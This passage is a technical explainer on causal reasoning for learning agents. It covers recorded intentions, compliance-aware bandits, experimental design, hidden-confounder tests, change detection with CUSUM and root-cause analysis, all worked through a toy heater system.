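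The heater gives a similar result if the agent wants the highest possible yield, because the highest setting is then best in any weather. But if the agent wants a yield of exactly 105, the right setting depends on the weather, so an intention that reveals the weather is valuable. The value of the intention depends on whether the hidden state changes which action is best.

A causal graph can sometimes show in advance that an agent's intention won't help it choose. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) shows that the intention has no value if the graph implies that it is independent of the outcome. An intention can also be related to the outcome, as in the clinic, and still be useless for choosing.

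It is unclear how often an intention is worth recording in practice. Lange and Kording expect manipulative environments to be rare, and cite the casino paper for such environments. Casinos that make two machines tie at exactly 30% are surely rare, but the problem can also arise without an adversary. Neither the doctor who favours wealthy patients nor the patients are trying to mislead anyone.

The agent's intention matters only if a hidden condition both influences the choice and changes which option is best. Bareinboim and colleagues defend the casino example as realistic by citing psychological research on how often people are unaware of the reasons for their decisions. That research makes the first requirement plausible but provides little evidence about the second. Both simulated examples in the 2015 paper use invented payouts, so they show that the effect is possible but not that it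 is common.

### When the agent can only recommend

The regret decision criterion also assumes that someone can overrule the intended action. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) warns that a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined but impossible to test. In medicine, for example, overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical, as *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) notes. The algorithm in that paper only recommends a treatment, then observes which treatment the patient takes and the outcome.

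A patient's decision to ignore the advice may reveal information the algorithm could not observe. The decision comes too late to help choose that patient's treatment, but the algorithm can learn from it for future patients. The difficulty is deciding which option to credit for the outcome.

Suppose half the patients are rich and half are poor, in an example from Della Penna and colleagues. Rich patients always take the treatment, which lowers their chance of a good outcome from 100% to 75%. Poor patients take it only if the algorithm recommends it, and it lowers their chance from 50% to 25%. If the algorithm recommends the treatment to a random half of all patients, three ways of assigning credit give these success rates:

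| Credit goes to | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The option recommended | 50% | 62.5% |
| The option taken | 58.3% | 50% |
| The option recommended, if the patient took it | 50% | 50% |

Only the first method reveals that the treatment is harmful. The second makes it look beneficial, because most of the people who take it are rich and healthier to begin with. The third shows no difference.

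The first method is safe because it compares randomly assigned recommendations, but patients who ignore the advice dilute the effect it measures. If the treatment works equally well for everyone and nobody does the opposite of what they are told, crediting the option each patient took gives a clearer answer and lets the algorithm learn faster.

Della Penna and colleagues therefore combine the methods. One of their algorithms runs three learners, one for each way of assigning credit, while a fourth learns which of them to rely on. Another normally uses ordinary Thompson sampling based on recommendations, but switches to the combined algorithm when two random draws from the Thompson sampler differ, which happens less often as the sampler's uncertainty shrinks.

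They tested the algorithms in simulations based on the International Stroke Trial, which recorded treatment, compliance and survival for 19,422 patients. Compared with assigning treatments at random, the two combined algorithms saved 9.2 and 8.9 more lives per 10,000 simulated patients, while the best algorithm that ignored compliance saved 7.9 more. This is modest evidence that compliance data help, because the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers had to assume that patients who did not comply had received the opposite treatment. Crediting the option taken did better than either combined algorithm on these data, even though it fails badly in the example of the rich and poor patients.

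### Intentions in artificial agents

A standard bandit algorithm chooses using only past results and random numbers, so recording its intended choice reveals nothing about the current hidden state that isn't already in its log. An intention is informative only if whatever produced it responded to something the final decision-maker cannot see.

One way to arrange this is to have a person propose an action and a machine make the final decision. Skalnes describes a car in which a computer in the steering wheel senses which way the driver wants to turn, then decides which way to go. The driver's choice may reflect road conditions that the computer cannot detect. This works if the computer reads the choice accurately and the road does not change before the computer acts. The car is also less autonomous because it needs a driver. Bareinboim and colleagues suggest limiting how often the machine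 can request human input, for example to 10% of driving time.

The same division could exist within a single machine. A robot might have a fast controller that proposes movements from raw camera images, and a planner that receives only a few measurements and makes the final decision. The planner could then use the controller's proposals to infer something about the floor that the measurements leave out. A language-model agent could likewise write down its intended action before reconsidering it. But the written intention would reveal a hidden disturbance only if the disturbance had left some trace in the model's input. If the model can still read that input when it reconsiders, the written intention adds no new information.

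Recording an intention also raises practical problems. Agents change their minds as they deliberate, and Bareinboim and colleagues count only the final choice before the interruption as the intention. The process that produces the intentions has to stay the same while the agent learns from them. If a gambler learned to distrust instinct and began to feel drawn to the better machine, a computer that kept reversing the gambler's choices would then pick the worse machine.

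Sequences of actions are harder still. In another of Skalnes's examples, the computer can change both the driver's turn signal and the steering. If it changes the signal, the driver may want to steer differently. The computer then never learns how the driver would have steered if it had left the signal alone.

### Imitating a better-informed demonstrator

An agent can also learn by watching someone else, who may be able to see the hidden cause. Suppose an operator can see the weather and wants a yield of 105. Since Y = 45 + 6A + 4H, the operator sets the heater to 12⅔ in cold weather and 7⅓ in warm weather, and gets exactly 105 every time.

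An agent that records only the settings and yields will see the same yield at both settings, and may conclude that the heater has no effect. If it instead copies the operator by using each setting half the time, without knowing the weather, it gets these yields:

| Setting | Cold weather | Warm weather |
|---|---|---|
| 12⅔ | 105 | 137 |
| 7⅓ | 73 | 105 |

Copying gives a perfect yield half the time and misses by 32 the other half. A constant setting of 10 always misses by 16, so the average error is the same, but copying misses by twice as much when it fails.

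In the casino, an expert who could see the hidden state and play on each gambler's behalf would win 45% of the time on either machine. An imitator that copied how often the expert used each machine would win only 30%. But a gambler who noted which machine they felt drawn to before each of the expert's plays would soon notice that the expert always chose the other one. By doing the same, the gambler could match the expert's win rate without learning why the strategy worked.

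A demonstrator who sees more does not necessarily choose better. The physicians in the clinic know their patients' ages, but only 20% of their patients recover. An imitator that assigned the two treatments at random, in the same proportions as the physicians, would achieve a 24% recovery rate. Giving everyone treatment 0 would raise the rate to 40%, but the clinic's records misleadingly make that treatment look worse than the other.

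Bareinboim and colleagues give a graphical condition for when an agent can match an expert by copying. When copying is not enough, the agent can run its own experiments or look for a measurement that reflects what the expert saw. If it can do neither, it may still be able to use the records to bound the effects. In the heater system, the storage tank's temperature is such a measurement, because C = 20 + H. An agent that recorded it alongside the operator's settings would find that the operator chose 12⅔ whenever the tank was at 16 and 7⅓ whenever it was at 24, and could follow the same rule.

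## Designing interventions that tell a disturbance from a cause

An agent with no expert to copy has to learn about the hidden influence from its own trials, which it can choose so that a disturbance and a cause affect the data differently. Carpentries Incubator's *Experimental Design Principles* lists replication, randomisation and blocking as the core principles of experimental design. Together they prevent most of the false slopes and false arrows in the heater examples, and they let the agent test whether two variables move together because one causes the other or because something hidden moves both.

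### Repeat a setting

The agent should first run the same setting several times. At a = 10, B is 21 in some trials and 29 in others. A deterministic equation in A gives only one value of B for each value of a, so something other than A must be changing B. An agent that tries each setting only once cannot draw this conclusion, because some curve will always pass through all its points.

Two trials have the same weather half the time, so a single repeat can easily miss the disturbance. Five trials all have the same weather in only one session out of 16. The repeats also show which variables the disturbance affects. With the dial in the same place, when B is 8 higher, C is also 8 higher and the yield is 32 higher.

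Repeats are also the agent's only direct measure of noise. JMP's *Key Principles of Experimental Design* recommends running trials in random order and resetting the conditions after each one. If the agent reads the thermometer twice without resetting the heater, it has one trial with two readings, and it will underestimate how much trials differ. The repeats should also be far apart in time. If the same weather lasts for several trials, five repeats in a row will give similar results and hide the disturbance. Stat-Ease, which sells software for designing experiments, advises spreading repeated settings through the experiment.

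### Leave the system alone in some trials

In some trials the agent should change nothing. If the readings still vary, its interventions did not cause the variation. These null trials also provide the baseline that several of the methods below need.

A sham trial, a variant of the null trial, tests the side effects of intervening. Suppose the agent has to open the chamber to move the dial, and the draught cools the vessel by 3. B then averages 62 at a = 30 instead of 65. If the agent compares this with untouched trials at a = 10, where B averages 25, it gets a slope of 1.85. In a sham trial, the agent opens the chamber, moves the dial away from 10 and back again, and closes the chamber. B averages 22 in these trials, 3 lower than in the untouched trials because of the draught, and comparing 22 with 62 gives the correct slope of 2.

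### Randomise the order

When the weather warmed by 0.5 per trial, raising the dial step by step inflated the heater's effect on the yield from 6 to 8. The agent can run the same three settings in six different orders:

| Order of settings | Measured slope of Y |
|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 | 8 |
| 10, 12, 11 | 7 |
| 11, 10, 12 | 7 |
| 11, 12, 10 | 5 |
| 12, 10, 11 | 5 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 4 |

The six slopes average exactly 6, so an agent that picks an order at random is right on average, but it still has one chance in six of picking the ascending order. Stat-Ease suggests drawing again when the random order forms such a pattern. In longer experiments, the order is unlikely to match the drift closely.

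If the agent knows the drift is slow, it can also use blocking: grouping trials that are close together in time and comparing settings only within each group. In a block that runs 10, 30, 30, 10, a steady drift cancels because H has the same average at both settings. Blocking does not remove the effect of weather that changes independently at every trial.

DeLoach's *The Modern Design of Experiments for Configuration Aerodynamics* discusses NASA tests in which some parts of the set-up are hard to change and so inconvenient to randomise. Restricting the randomisation complicates the analysis and forces a compromise between quality and productivity. The heater agent would face the same choice if the vessel took an hour to cool. It could keep the dial at one setting for a few trials at a time and randomise the order of these groups. It would then have to count groups, not single trials, when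 estimating the noise from slow changes in the weather.

### Use large contrasts

With n trials at each of two settings, the standard error of the slope of B is

4 · √(2/n) / (gap between the settings)

where 4 is the typical size of H. Five trials at each of 10 and 30 give a standard error of 0.13. Fifty trials at each of 10 and 12 give 0.4, so the agent does ten times the work for an estimate three times worse. The same formula applies to C, so a wide gap also shrinks the false slope that links A to C.

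But trials at two distant settings can't show the shape of the relation between them. A straight line would pass through both averages even if the heater worked less well at high settings. Five more trials at a = 20 give a rough check, since the average of B there should lie midway between the other two if the relation is straight. The standard error of that comparison is about 2.2, so the check would detect a strong bend but not a slight one.

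### Separate a shared cause from a direct arrow

B and C rise and fall together in the repeats at a = 10. There are three simple explanations: B warms C, C warms B, or something hidden warms both. Raising dial A from 10 to 30 raises B by 40 but doesn't change C, which is evidence against the first explanation.

To choose between the other two, the agent can raise C's base level by 10, for example with a small heater in the storage tank.

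| | C | B if H drives both | B if C causes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C left alone, cold weather | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| C left alone, warm weather | 24 | 29 | 29 |
| C raised by 10, cold weather | 26 | 21 | 31 |
| C raised by 10, warm weather | 34 | 29 | 39 |

B still averages 25 if H drives both, but rises to an average of 35 if C causes B. With five trials in each condition, the standard error of the difference is 2.5, so a change of 10 is easy to see. The yield also distinguishes the two cases, rising by 10 in the first and by 40 in the second.

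*A Full DAG Score-Based Algorithm for Learning Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes cases in which no learning algorithm can distinguish a hidden common cause of two variables from a direct causal link between them by observation alone. Intervening works because the agent changes a variable independently of the hidden cause. If the two variables become independent whichever one the agent randomises, neither causes the other, as *Computationally and statistically efficient learning of causal Bayes nets using path queries* (2017) explains.

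#### When there is both an arrow and a hidden cause

The test on C checks whether an arrow exists, but even if it does, there may also be a hidden common cause. Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and Bareinboim (2017), in *Experimental Design for Learning Causal Graphs with Latent Variables*, look for one with a "do-see" test, which compares how one variable behaves when the agent sees another take some value with how it behaves when the agent forces that value. If no hidden influence or other indirect route links the two variables, the results agree.

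In the heater system with a = 10, the yield is 121 whenever the agent sees B at 29, because B reaches 29 only in warm weather. If the agent forces B to 29, the weather can be warm or cold, and the yield is 121 or 113, averaging 117. Because this average is 4 below the yield seen without forcing, B and Y must have some connection besides the arrow from B to Y.

The agent can then find which variables the hidden link connects. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) blocks other routes between the two variables before making the comparison, partly by holding the outcome's direct causes constant. Here, C is a direct cause of the yield, Y. Among trials with C at 24, the yield is 121 whether the agent observed B at 29 or set it to 29. The gap disappears, so H affects the yield only through B and C, and the hidden link must be between B and C.

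This test needs more data than a test for an arrow. Forcing B to 20 and then to 30 changes the yield by 30, against noise of 4 in either direction. The do-see gap is only 4, so the agent needs about nine forced trials to bring the standard error down to a third of the gap. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) shows that in general graphs, too, detecting hidden confounders takes more samples than learning which variables lie upstream of which. It also shows that an agent that only wants the best action can skip the test for some pairs.

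### How many experiments a large system needs

Testing every pair separately is practical with four variables but not with a thousand. Kocaoglu and colleagues reduce the work by randomising many variables at once. Their method numbers the variables in binary and runs two experiments for each digit, one randomising every variable with a 1 in that position and the other randomising every variable with a 0. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises the first and leaves the second free, and another does the reverse. If a randomised variable and a free one still vary together, the first must affect the second, because randomising it stops hidden causes from influencing it. For 1,000 variables, this takes 20 experiments.

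The 20 experiments show which variables affect which others, directly or through intermediates. Further experiments identify the direct arrows, and a last set finds the hidden common causes. The total grows roughly as

d · log²n + d² · log n

where n is the number of variables and d is the largest number of direct connections that any variable has. A naive search for hidden causes would need a number of experiments that grows as n².

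These results count experiments, each of which may take many trials. Kocaoglu and colleagues assume that each experiment yields enough data to settle every question about independence. They also assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, never because two effects cancel. A disturbance whose effects on the yield through B and C cancel, as in the earlier example, would violate this assumption. An agent with a dozen trials can still randomise several variables together, but the guarantee would not apply.

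### Graphs that stay indistinguishable

An agent that cannot run every experiment is left with an equivalence class. Suppose the heater agent does not record C, and it wants to know whether A affects the yield only through B or also directly. Two graphs are possible, where ↔ marks a hidden common cause:

- Graph 1: A → B → Y, with B ↔ Y
- Graph 2: A → B → Y, with B ↔ Y and also A → Y

The obvious test, comparing trials that have the same B but different settings of A, wrongly suggests here that A has a direct effect. B is 29 both at a = 10 in warm weather and at a = 14 in cold weather, but the yields are 121 and 113. The weather causes this whole difference. By choosing trials with equal B, the agent has paired high settings of A with cold weather.

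*Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu, 2025) uses a pair of graphs with this structure. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. Soft interventions on the middle variable, including shifts, can't distinguish the two graphs, but a hard intervention can. Under do(B = 29), the yield is 113 or 121 equally often at every setting of A if Graph 1 is correct, while its average changes with A if Graph 2 is correct.

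The heater agent can also distinguish the two graphs with soft interventions if it knows that its equations are linear. Shifting B shows that each unit of B adds 3 to the yield. Each unit of A adds 2 to B and 6 to the yield. Since 2 × 3 = 6, the route through B accounts for the whole effect, and there is no direct arrow from A to the yield. Without such an assumption about the form of the equations, an agent can't distinguish the graphs with soft interventions.

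Kocaoglu and colleagues worked out the equivalence classes for soft interventions with hidden confounders in 2019, and Zhou and colleagues have since done so for hard ones. To compare the two kinds of intervention, Zhou and colleagues listed all 34,752 possible graphs on four variables, including those with hidden common causes. They then chose true graphs at random and supplied data from two conditions, each with an intervention on one variable or none. On average, 677 graphs still fitted the data after hard interventions and 1,219 after soft ones. Both averages are rough, with standard errors of 228 and 362, but two conditions clearly leave many graphs possible.

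Hard interventions have a larger advantage over soft ones when hidden causes are common. In a test with five variables, Zhou and colleagues drew random graphs and checked how often they were equivalent to the true graph, meaning that data from the interventions can't distinguish the two. When hidden causes linked about 10% of pairs, 2.0% of the random graphs were equivalent under hard interventions and 2.4% under soft ones. When hidden causes linked about 90% of pairs, the rates were 3.4% and 9.3%.

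### When the agent doesn't know what it acted on

All these tests assume that the agent knows which variable it changed, but often it doesn't. Gene-editing tools can cut DNA at unintended sites, and a drug may act on several molecules that nobody has identified.

The simplest example in *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (He and Geng, 2016) has two variables joined by an arrow of unknown direction. If a hard intervention on the first variable makes the two independent, the arrow must have pointed into the first, because the intervention cut it. But if the agent doesn't know which variable it acted on, the same result is consistent with either direction.

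Null trials, in which the agent does not intervene, can help it work out which variables an intervention targeted. In *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019) compare each experiment with data from the undisturbed system. Only the targets change how they respond to their direct causes. They prove that the agent can use this difference to identify the targets, and so can narrow down the causal graph as far as if it had known them from the start.

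The proof requires that a target's behaviour visibly change, whichever other variables the agent holds constant. This condition fails in one counterexample. The first variable has a variance of 1, and the second equals the first plus noise with a variance of 1, so the second has a variance of 2. An intervention halves the first variable's effect on the second and raises the noise variance to 1.75. The second variable's variance is still 2, and a model in which the second variable causes the first, and the intervention targets the first, produces exactly the same data.

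A more important restriction is that Squires and colleagues assume there are no hidden variables, as Jiang and Aragam (2023) point out in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*. The leaking pump from the earlier example shows why this matters. Here the pump adds 8 to the vessel, and its return pipe adds 4 to the tank.

| | B, cold | B, warm | C, cold | C, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
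| Pump off | 21 | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Pump on | 29 | 37 | 20 | 28 |

An agent that ruled out hidden variables would notice that when B is 29, C is 24 with the pump off but 20 with it on. If the pump acted only on the vessel, and the vessel warmed the tank, C should be the same whenever B is the same. The agent would correctly conclude that the pump also acts on the tank.

The conclusion no longer follows once hidden variables are possible. Suppose the pump heats only the vessel, each degree in the vessel warms the tank by half a degree, and the weather affects both, so C = 7.5 + 0.5B + 0.5H. This equation fits every number in the table. More trials with the pump can't distinguish the two explanations, but turning up the dial can, because it heats the vessel without using the pipe. If C doesn't change, the vessel does not warm the tank.

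*Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets* (Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2020) covers the case in which both the targets and some of the variables are unknown. According to its published NeurIPS reviews, the paper defines equivalence between pairs, each consisting of a graph and a list of targets. For the pump, one pair has no arrow from B to C and lists both variables as targets, while the other has the arrow and lists only B. The paper's algorithm draws exactly the conclusions that all equivalent pairs share.

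### Treating unknown shifts as data

An agent can also learn from shifts that it did not make. *backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) assumes linear equations and data from several periods or experiments, called environments. In each environment, random shifts of unknown size act on some of the variables. Hidden variables may affect several observed ones, as long as they behave the same way in every environment.

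The method uses variances and covariances. Suppose the dial is fixed at 10 and, in a second period, someone keeps changing the tank's base temperature at random, with a variance of 25.

| | Variance of B | Variance of C | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Second period, if H drives both | 16 | 41 | 16 |
| Second period, if C causes B | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The weather affects both periods equally, so subtracting one period from the other removes its contribution. If H drives both variables, only the variance of C has changed. If C causes B, the shifts in C have also changed B, so the covariance has changed too.

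Two periods aren't enough, because B causing C could also raise all three numbers by 25. The agent needs a third period in which the shifts fall mainly on B. If C causes B, only the variance of B will then rise, but if B causes C, all three numbers will rise again.

For larger systems, let M be the matrix of direct effects between variables and ΔΣ the change in their covariance matrix from one environment to the others. If shifts to different variables are uncorrelated, then

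(I − M) ΔΣ (I − M)ᵀ

has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The algorithm searches for the one M that achieves this in every environment. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, at least three environments are necessary. Three are almost always sufficient if the strengths of the shifts vary independently across variables and environments. One of the three can consist of null trials.

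The assumption about hidden variables is easy to violate. If the variance of the weather rose from 16 to 41 in the second period, all three numbers in the table would rise by 25, just as they would if C caused B. With more environments and variables, the agent can sometimes detect the violation because no single M removes all the off-diagonal entries.

In simulations with ten environments, the method recovered the true graph when no variables were hidden, but returned two false arrows when some were. Making the shifts 50% stronger removed both errors, which is another reason to use large contrasts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also applied the method to three stock indices from 2000 to 2012. It traced the 2001 downturn to technology shares, the 2008 downturn to American shares and the August 2011 downturn to European shares. This agrees with the usual accounts of those crises, although nobody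 knows the stock market's true causal graph.

### When some trials go missing

The methods described so far assume that the agent's data include every trial. But an experiment may recruit only some subjects or discard some results, and either can add a false arrow to the agent's causal graph even if the agent chose its interventions at random.

*When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) considers experiments whose participants are selected before the intervention. In its invented population, blood glucose and hearing are unrelated, but both contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and a trial enrols only patients with the disease. Among these patients, those with low glucose tend to have high values for hearing, since otherwise they would not have become ill. The trial then lowers some patients' glucose, which changes the relation between glucose and hearing but leaves their hearing unchanged.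 Standard algorithms infer from this pattern that hearing affects glucose levels.

In *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-Treatment Selection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) study selection that happens after the intervention. Laboratories often keep only the cells that pass a quality check, and some clinical tr, analyses include only the participants who attended most of their visits. Suppose the heater agent's software discards as faulty any trial in which B and C add up to less than 45. When the agent leaves C alone, B and C add up to 37 in the cold trials, so the software discards those trials and B averages 29 in the rest. When the agent raises C by 10, the sum in the cold trials rises to 47, so the software keeps them and B averages 25, which makes heating the tank seem to cool the vessel by 4.

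Luo and colleagues show that selection can make two variables each appear to affect the other, which causation cannot do in a system without feedback. If the heater agent raises B by 10 instead, the cold trials survive the filter again, and the average of C falls from 24 to 20. Each variable now appears to lower the other, so the agent should suspect the filter. Luo and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses such patterns to separate causes, hidden confounders and selection as far as the data allow. An agent that controls its own records can more simply keep every trial, including the failures.

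### Finding out what the agent can affect

A robot may receive dozens of sensor readings and need to know only which of them its actions influence. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a method for this called interventional boundary discovery. It sorts the readings into those that respond to the agent's actions and "distractors", which do not. It does not try to recover the causal graph.

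The procedure has four steps:

1. Run 80 baseline episodes of 200 steps each, using smooth, wave-like actions that respond weakly to the robot's state.
2. Run 80 more episodes from the same starting conditions, but choose every action at random.
3. For each reading, calculate how much it typically changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps, and test whether this differs between the two sets of episodes. The longer intervals catch delayed effects.
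4. Correct for the number of tests, and keep the readings that still differ.

The random actions are independent of anything hidden. If a hidden process drives a reading and the robot's actions do not, the reading should behave the same way in both sets.

Liu and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks, adding between 6 and 100 distractors. Some imitated the statistics of real readings, and others drifted as the episode progressed. An ordinary learning algorithm then learned each task from the readings the method kept. In 11 of 12 settings, the algorithm did as well as when given exactly the right readings. In a target-reaching task with 50 distractors, it scored 929 with the method and 12 when it used every reading.

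These distractors had no hidden link with the actions, so Liu and colleagues added a harder test in which a hidden process affected the robot's baseline actions and also drove 12 distractors. They scored each method by F1, which is 1 if the method keeps all the right readings and no others. The table compares the method that intervenes with two that only observe. One of these predicts actions from the readings before and after them, and the other ranks readings by how much information they share with the actions.

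| The hidden process affects | Boundary discovery | Action prediction | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Actions only | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Distractors only | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

When the hidden process affected both, the shared-information method accepted 8.5 of the 12 distractors on average. Its score also fell when the process disturbed only the actions, so part of the decline had another cause. But boundary discovery hardly changed in any condition, as the theory of randomised actions predicts.

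The method assumes that the system works the same way throughout the probing. If the heater agent ran all its baseline episodes first and the weather then became more changeable, C would differ between the two sets, and the agent would wrongly conclude that it controlled the tank. Running both kinds of episode in random order would protect against this. The standard version can also miss a reading whose average level changes but whose movements do not, so Liu and colleagues suggest adding a test of averages. Even if the method worked perfectly, the heater agent would learn only that its dial affects B and Y but not C. To learn that the effect on Y passes through B, it would still have to intervene on B.

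## Detecting a disturbance and finding where it entered

An agent whose experiments have gone well has a working model: equations that fit, and a fair idea of how much the weather usually moves the readings. Conditions can still change afterwards. The season turns, a seal starts to leak or someone tampers with a valve, and the agent has to notice from its readings alone. It can start with its residuals. In the heater system there are three:

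- r_B = B − (5 + 2A)
- r_C = C − 20
- r_Y = Y − (10 + 3B + C)

The residuals of B and C both equal H, and the residual of Y is always zero. When H takes only two values, the tank always reads 16 or 24, so a single reading of 30 proves that something has changed. Detection is harder when normal and abnormal readings overlap. So let H instead follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with the same average of 0 and standard deviation of 4, until the season changes and the average rises.

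A mistaken equation produces residuals too. If the true effect of A on B were 2.1 instead of 2, r_B would average 1 at a = 10 and 3 at a = 30 in every season. The agent should therefore compare its residuals across both settings and dates. If it returns to an old setting and the residuals there have shifted, the original equation may have been right, but something has changed since.

### Adding up weak evidence

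The simplest alarm, called a Shewhart chart in factories, goes off when a single residual is too large. Setting the limit for r_C at 12.4 gives one false alarm per 1,000 trials. With that limit, the alarm takes about 7 trials on average to detect a rise of 8 in the average of H, and about 55 to detect a rise of 4.

This alarm is slow because it ignores all earlier readings, as Xie, Zou and colleagues point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021). The CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum") uses them. It works as follows:

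1. Choose a change to look for, such as a rise of 8 in the average of r_C.
2. After each trial, calculate the log-likelihood ratio, ℓ. This is the natural logarithm of how probable the residual would be after the change, divided by how probable it would be before. Here ℓ = (r_C − 4)/2.
3. Add ℓ to a running total W, and reset W to zero if it falls below zero.
4. Raise the alarm when W reaches a threshold.

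In symbols, Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ). A safe threshold is the logarithm of the desired number of trials between false alarms, and ln 1,000 is about 6.9. In this run, the weather changes just before trial 4:

| Trial | r_C | ℓ | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −6 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The alarm goes off on the fourth trial after the change, although no single reading reached 12.4. Before a change, ℓ is negative on average, so without the resets W would keep sinking further below zero. After a real change, W would then have to climb back to zero first, delaying the alarm.

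After the change, the average of ℓ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution differs from the old one. The typical delay is therefore roughly

ln(mean number of trials between false alarms) / KL divergence

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Keeping the false-alarm rate low requires a certain amount of evidence, and each observation supplies a limited amount. The paper applies the formula to language models that start making things up partway through a text. Its signal supplies about 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or part of one), so with one false alarm per 1,000 tokens, even an ideal detector would need about two tokens to detect the change.

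For a normal distribution, the KL divergence is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. With one false alarm per 1,000 trials, the formula gives a delay of about 14 trials for a lasting shift of one standard deviation and about 3.5 for a shift of two. Making false alarms 1,000 times rarer, at one per million trials, only doubles the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, to 28 trials.

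According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved in 1971 that no procedure has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM in the limit of very rare false alarms. The formula is also accurate only in that limit and overstates the delay elsewhere. If the agent tunes its threshold to get exactly one false alarm per 1,000 trials, it detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 trials. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the formula gives 1,380 trials, but the true figure is about 250. Xie and colleagues plot an example with a shift this small, too small to see by eye. CUSUM detected it after 60 observations in that example, but with half the threshold it would have raised a false alarm long before the change.

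The agent also has to choose the size and direction of the change it looks for. If it sets up CUSUM for a rise of 8 and the average rises by only 4, ℓ averages zero and the evidence doesn't build up. A detector set up for warming won't detect cooling either. The agent can run several detectors at once, for rises and falls of different sizes, but it then needs higher thresholds to keep the overall rate of false alarms down.

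### From the alarm to the source

Suppose the average of H has risen by 8 while the dial stays at 10. The average readings change as follows:

| | Before | After | Change | Change in standard deviations | Change in residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 25 | 33 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 20 | 28 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Y | 105 | 137 | 32 | 2 | 0 |

The disturbance entered at B and C and reached Y only through them. The residual of Y is still zero, so the equation for Y still holds, and the higher yield is just what a warmer vessel and tank should produce. Since r_B and r_C are also equal on every trial, a single hidden influence is a far better explanation than two that happen to agree. An agent that picks whichever reading moved most will wrongly choose the yield, and dividing each change by the usual spread of that reading produces a three-way tie.

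Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, turn this idea into a score for how unexpected a variable's value is given its direct causes. Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease*, apply the idea to medicine. They define the root causes of a patient's illness as the variables that received an outside shock, and find the shocks in the error terms of a linear model. A shock that greatly affects one patient can be barely visible in a comparison of group averages.

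In a linear system, the changes in the residuals are (I − M)x, where x holds the changes in the readings and M holds the direct effects between variables. The yield's residual changes by 32 − 3 × 8 − 8 = 0. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) notes that when a single variable receives the shock, only that variable's entry in (I − M)x is extreme.

Different faults leave different patterns:

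| Event | r_B | r_C | r_Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather warms the vessel and tank by 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Better insulation warms the vessel by 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The reaction itself yields 8 less | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| The vessel's thermometer reads 8 too high | 8 | 0 | −24 |

In the last row the vessel is no warmer than before, so the yield doesn't rise by the 24 that the false reading would imply. Only real changes affect what lies downstream, and Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, use this to tell them from measurement errors. In New York taxi records, their program found a trip with a recorded distance of 9.4 miles, a duration of 0.2 minutes and a fare of $2.50. It classed the distance as a measurement error because the other values fit a very short ride. It classed some $52 fares as real departures from the usual pricing,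 and these were the flat fare for trips to or from JFK airport.

The distinction disappears at the end of the chain because nothing lies downstream of the yield. Even with unlimited data, a yield meter that reads 8 too low would look the same as a reaction that yields 8 less. Suhr and colleagues also assume that no hidden variable affects two others, and they prefer explanations with few separate failures. Their program would have to treat warm weather as two failures, one in the vessel and one in the tank.

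### Root-cause analysis in real systems

Engineers face this problem in software made of many small services that call one another. Pham (2026), in *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis*, compared methods on 735 faults that researchers had injected into three such systems. Ranking individual measurements by how far they deviated put the faulty service first in 19% of cases, averaged over types of fault. A method that tests each measurement against its direct causes, using a causal graph learned from the data, did so in 56%.

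One reason for the gap is that faults can grow as they spread. If a service calls a slow one k times for each request, it accumulates k times the delay. Even after adjusting for each service's usual variation, its delay looks √k times as abnormal as the slow service's. But some of the 19% reflects poor scaling. In one case, a service with almost constant response times slowed from 4.6 to 5.0 milliseconds, and its score was 460 trillion because the method divided by a number close to zero.

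Pham's own method ranked the faulty service first in 68% of cases without a causal graph. It combines deviations in a service's internal state, such as memory use, with deviations that other services can see, such as response time. A service that is only affected by a fault elsewhere should show mainly the externally visible deviations. The 68% may be slightly too high, because Pham chose the method's settings on the same data. Accuracy rose to 81% when the method used only the first tenth of the data after each fault, probably because the symptoms had not yet spread. After an alarm, an agent should therefore look at the earliest abnormal trials first.

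#### When a confounder is hidden

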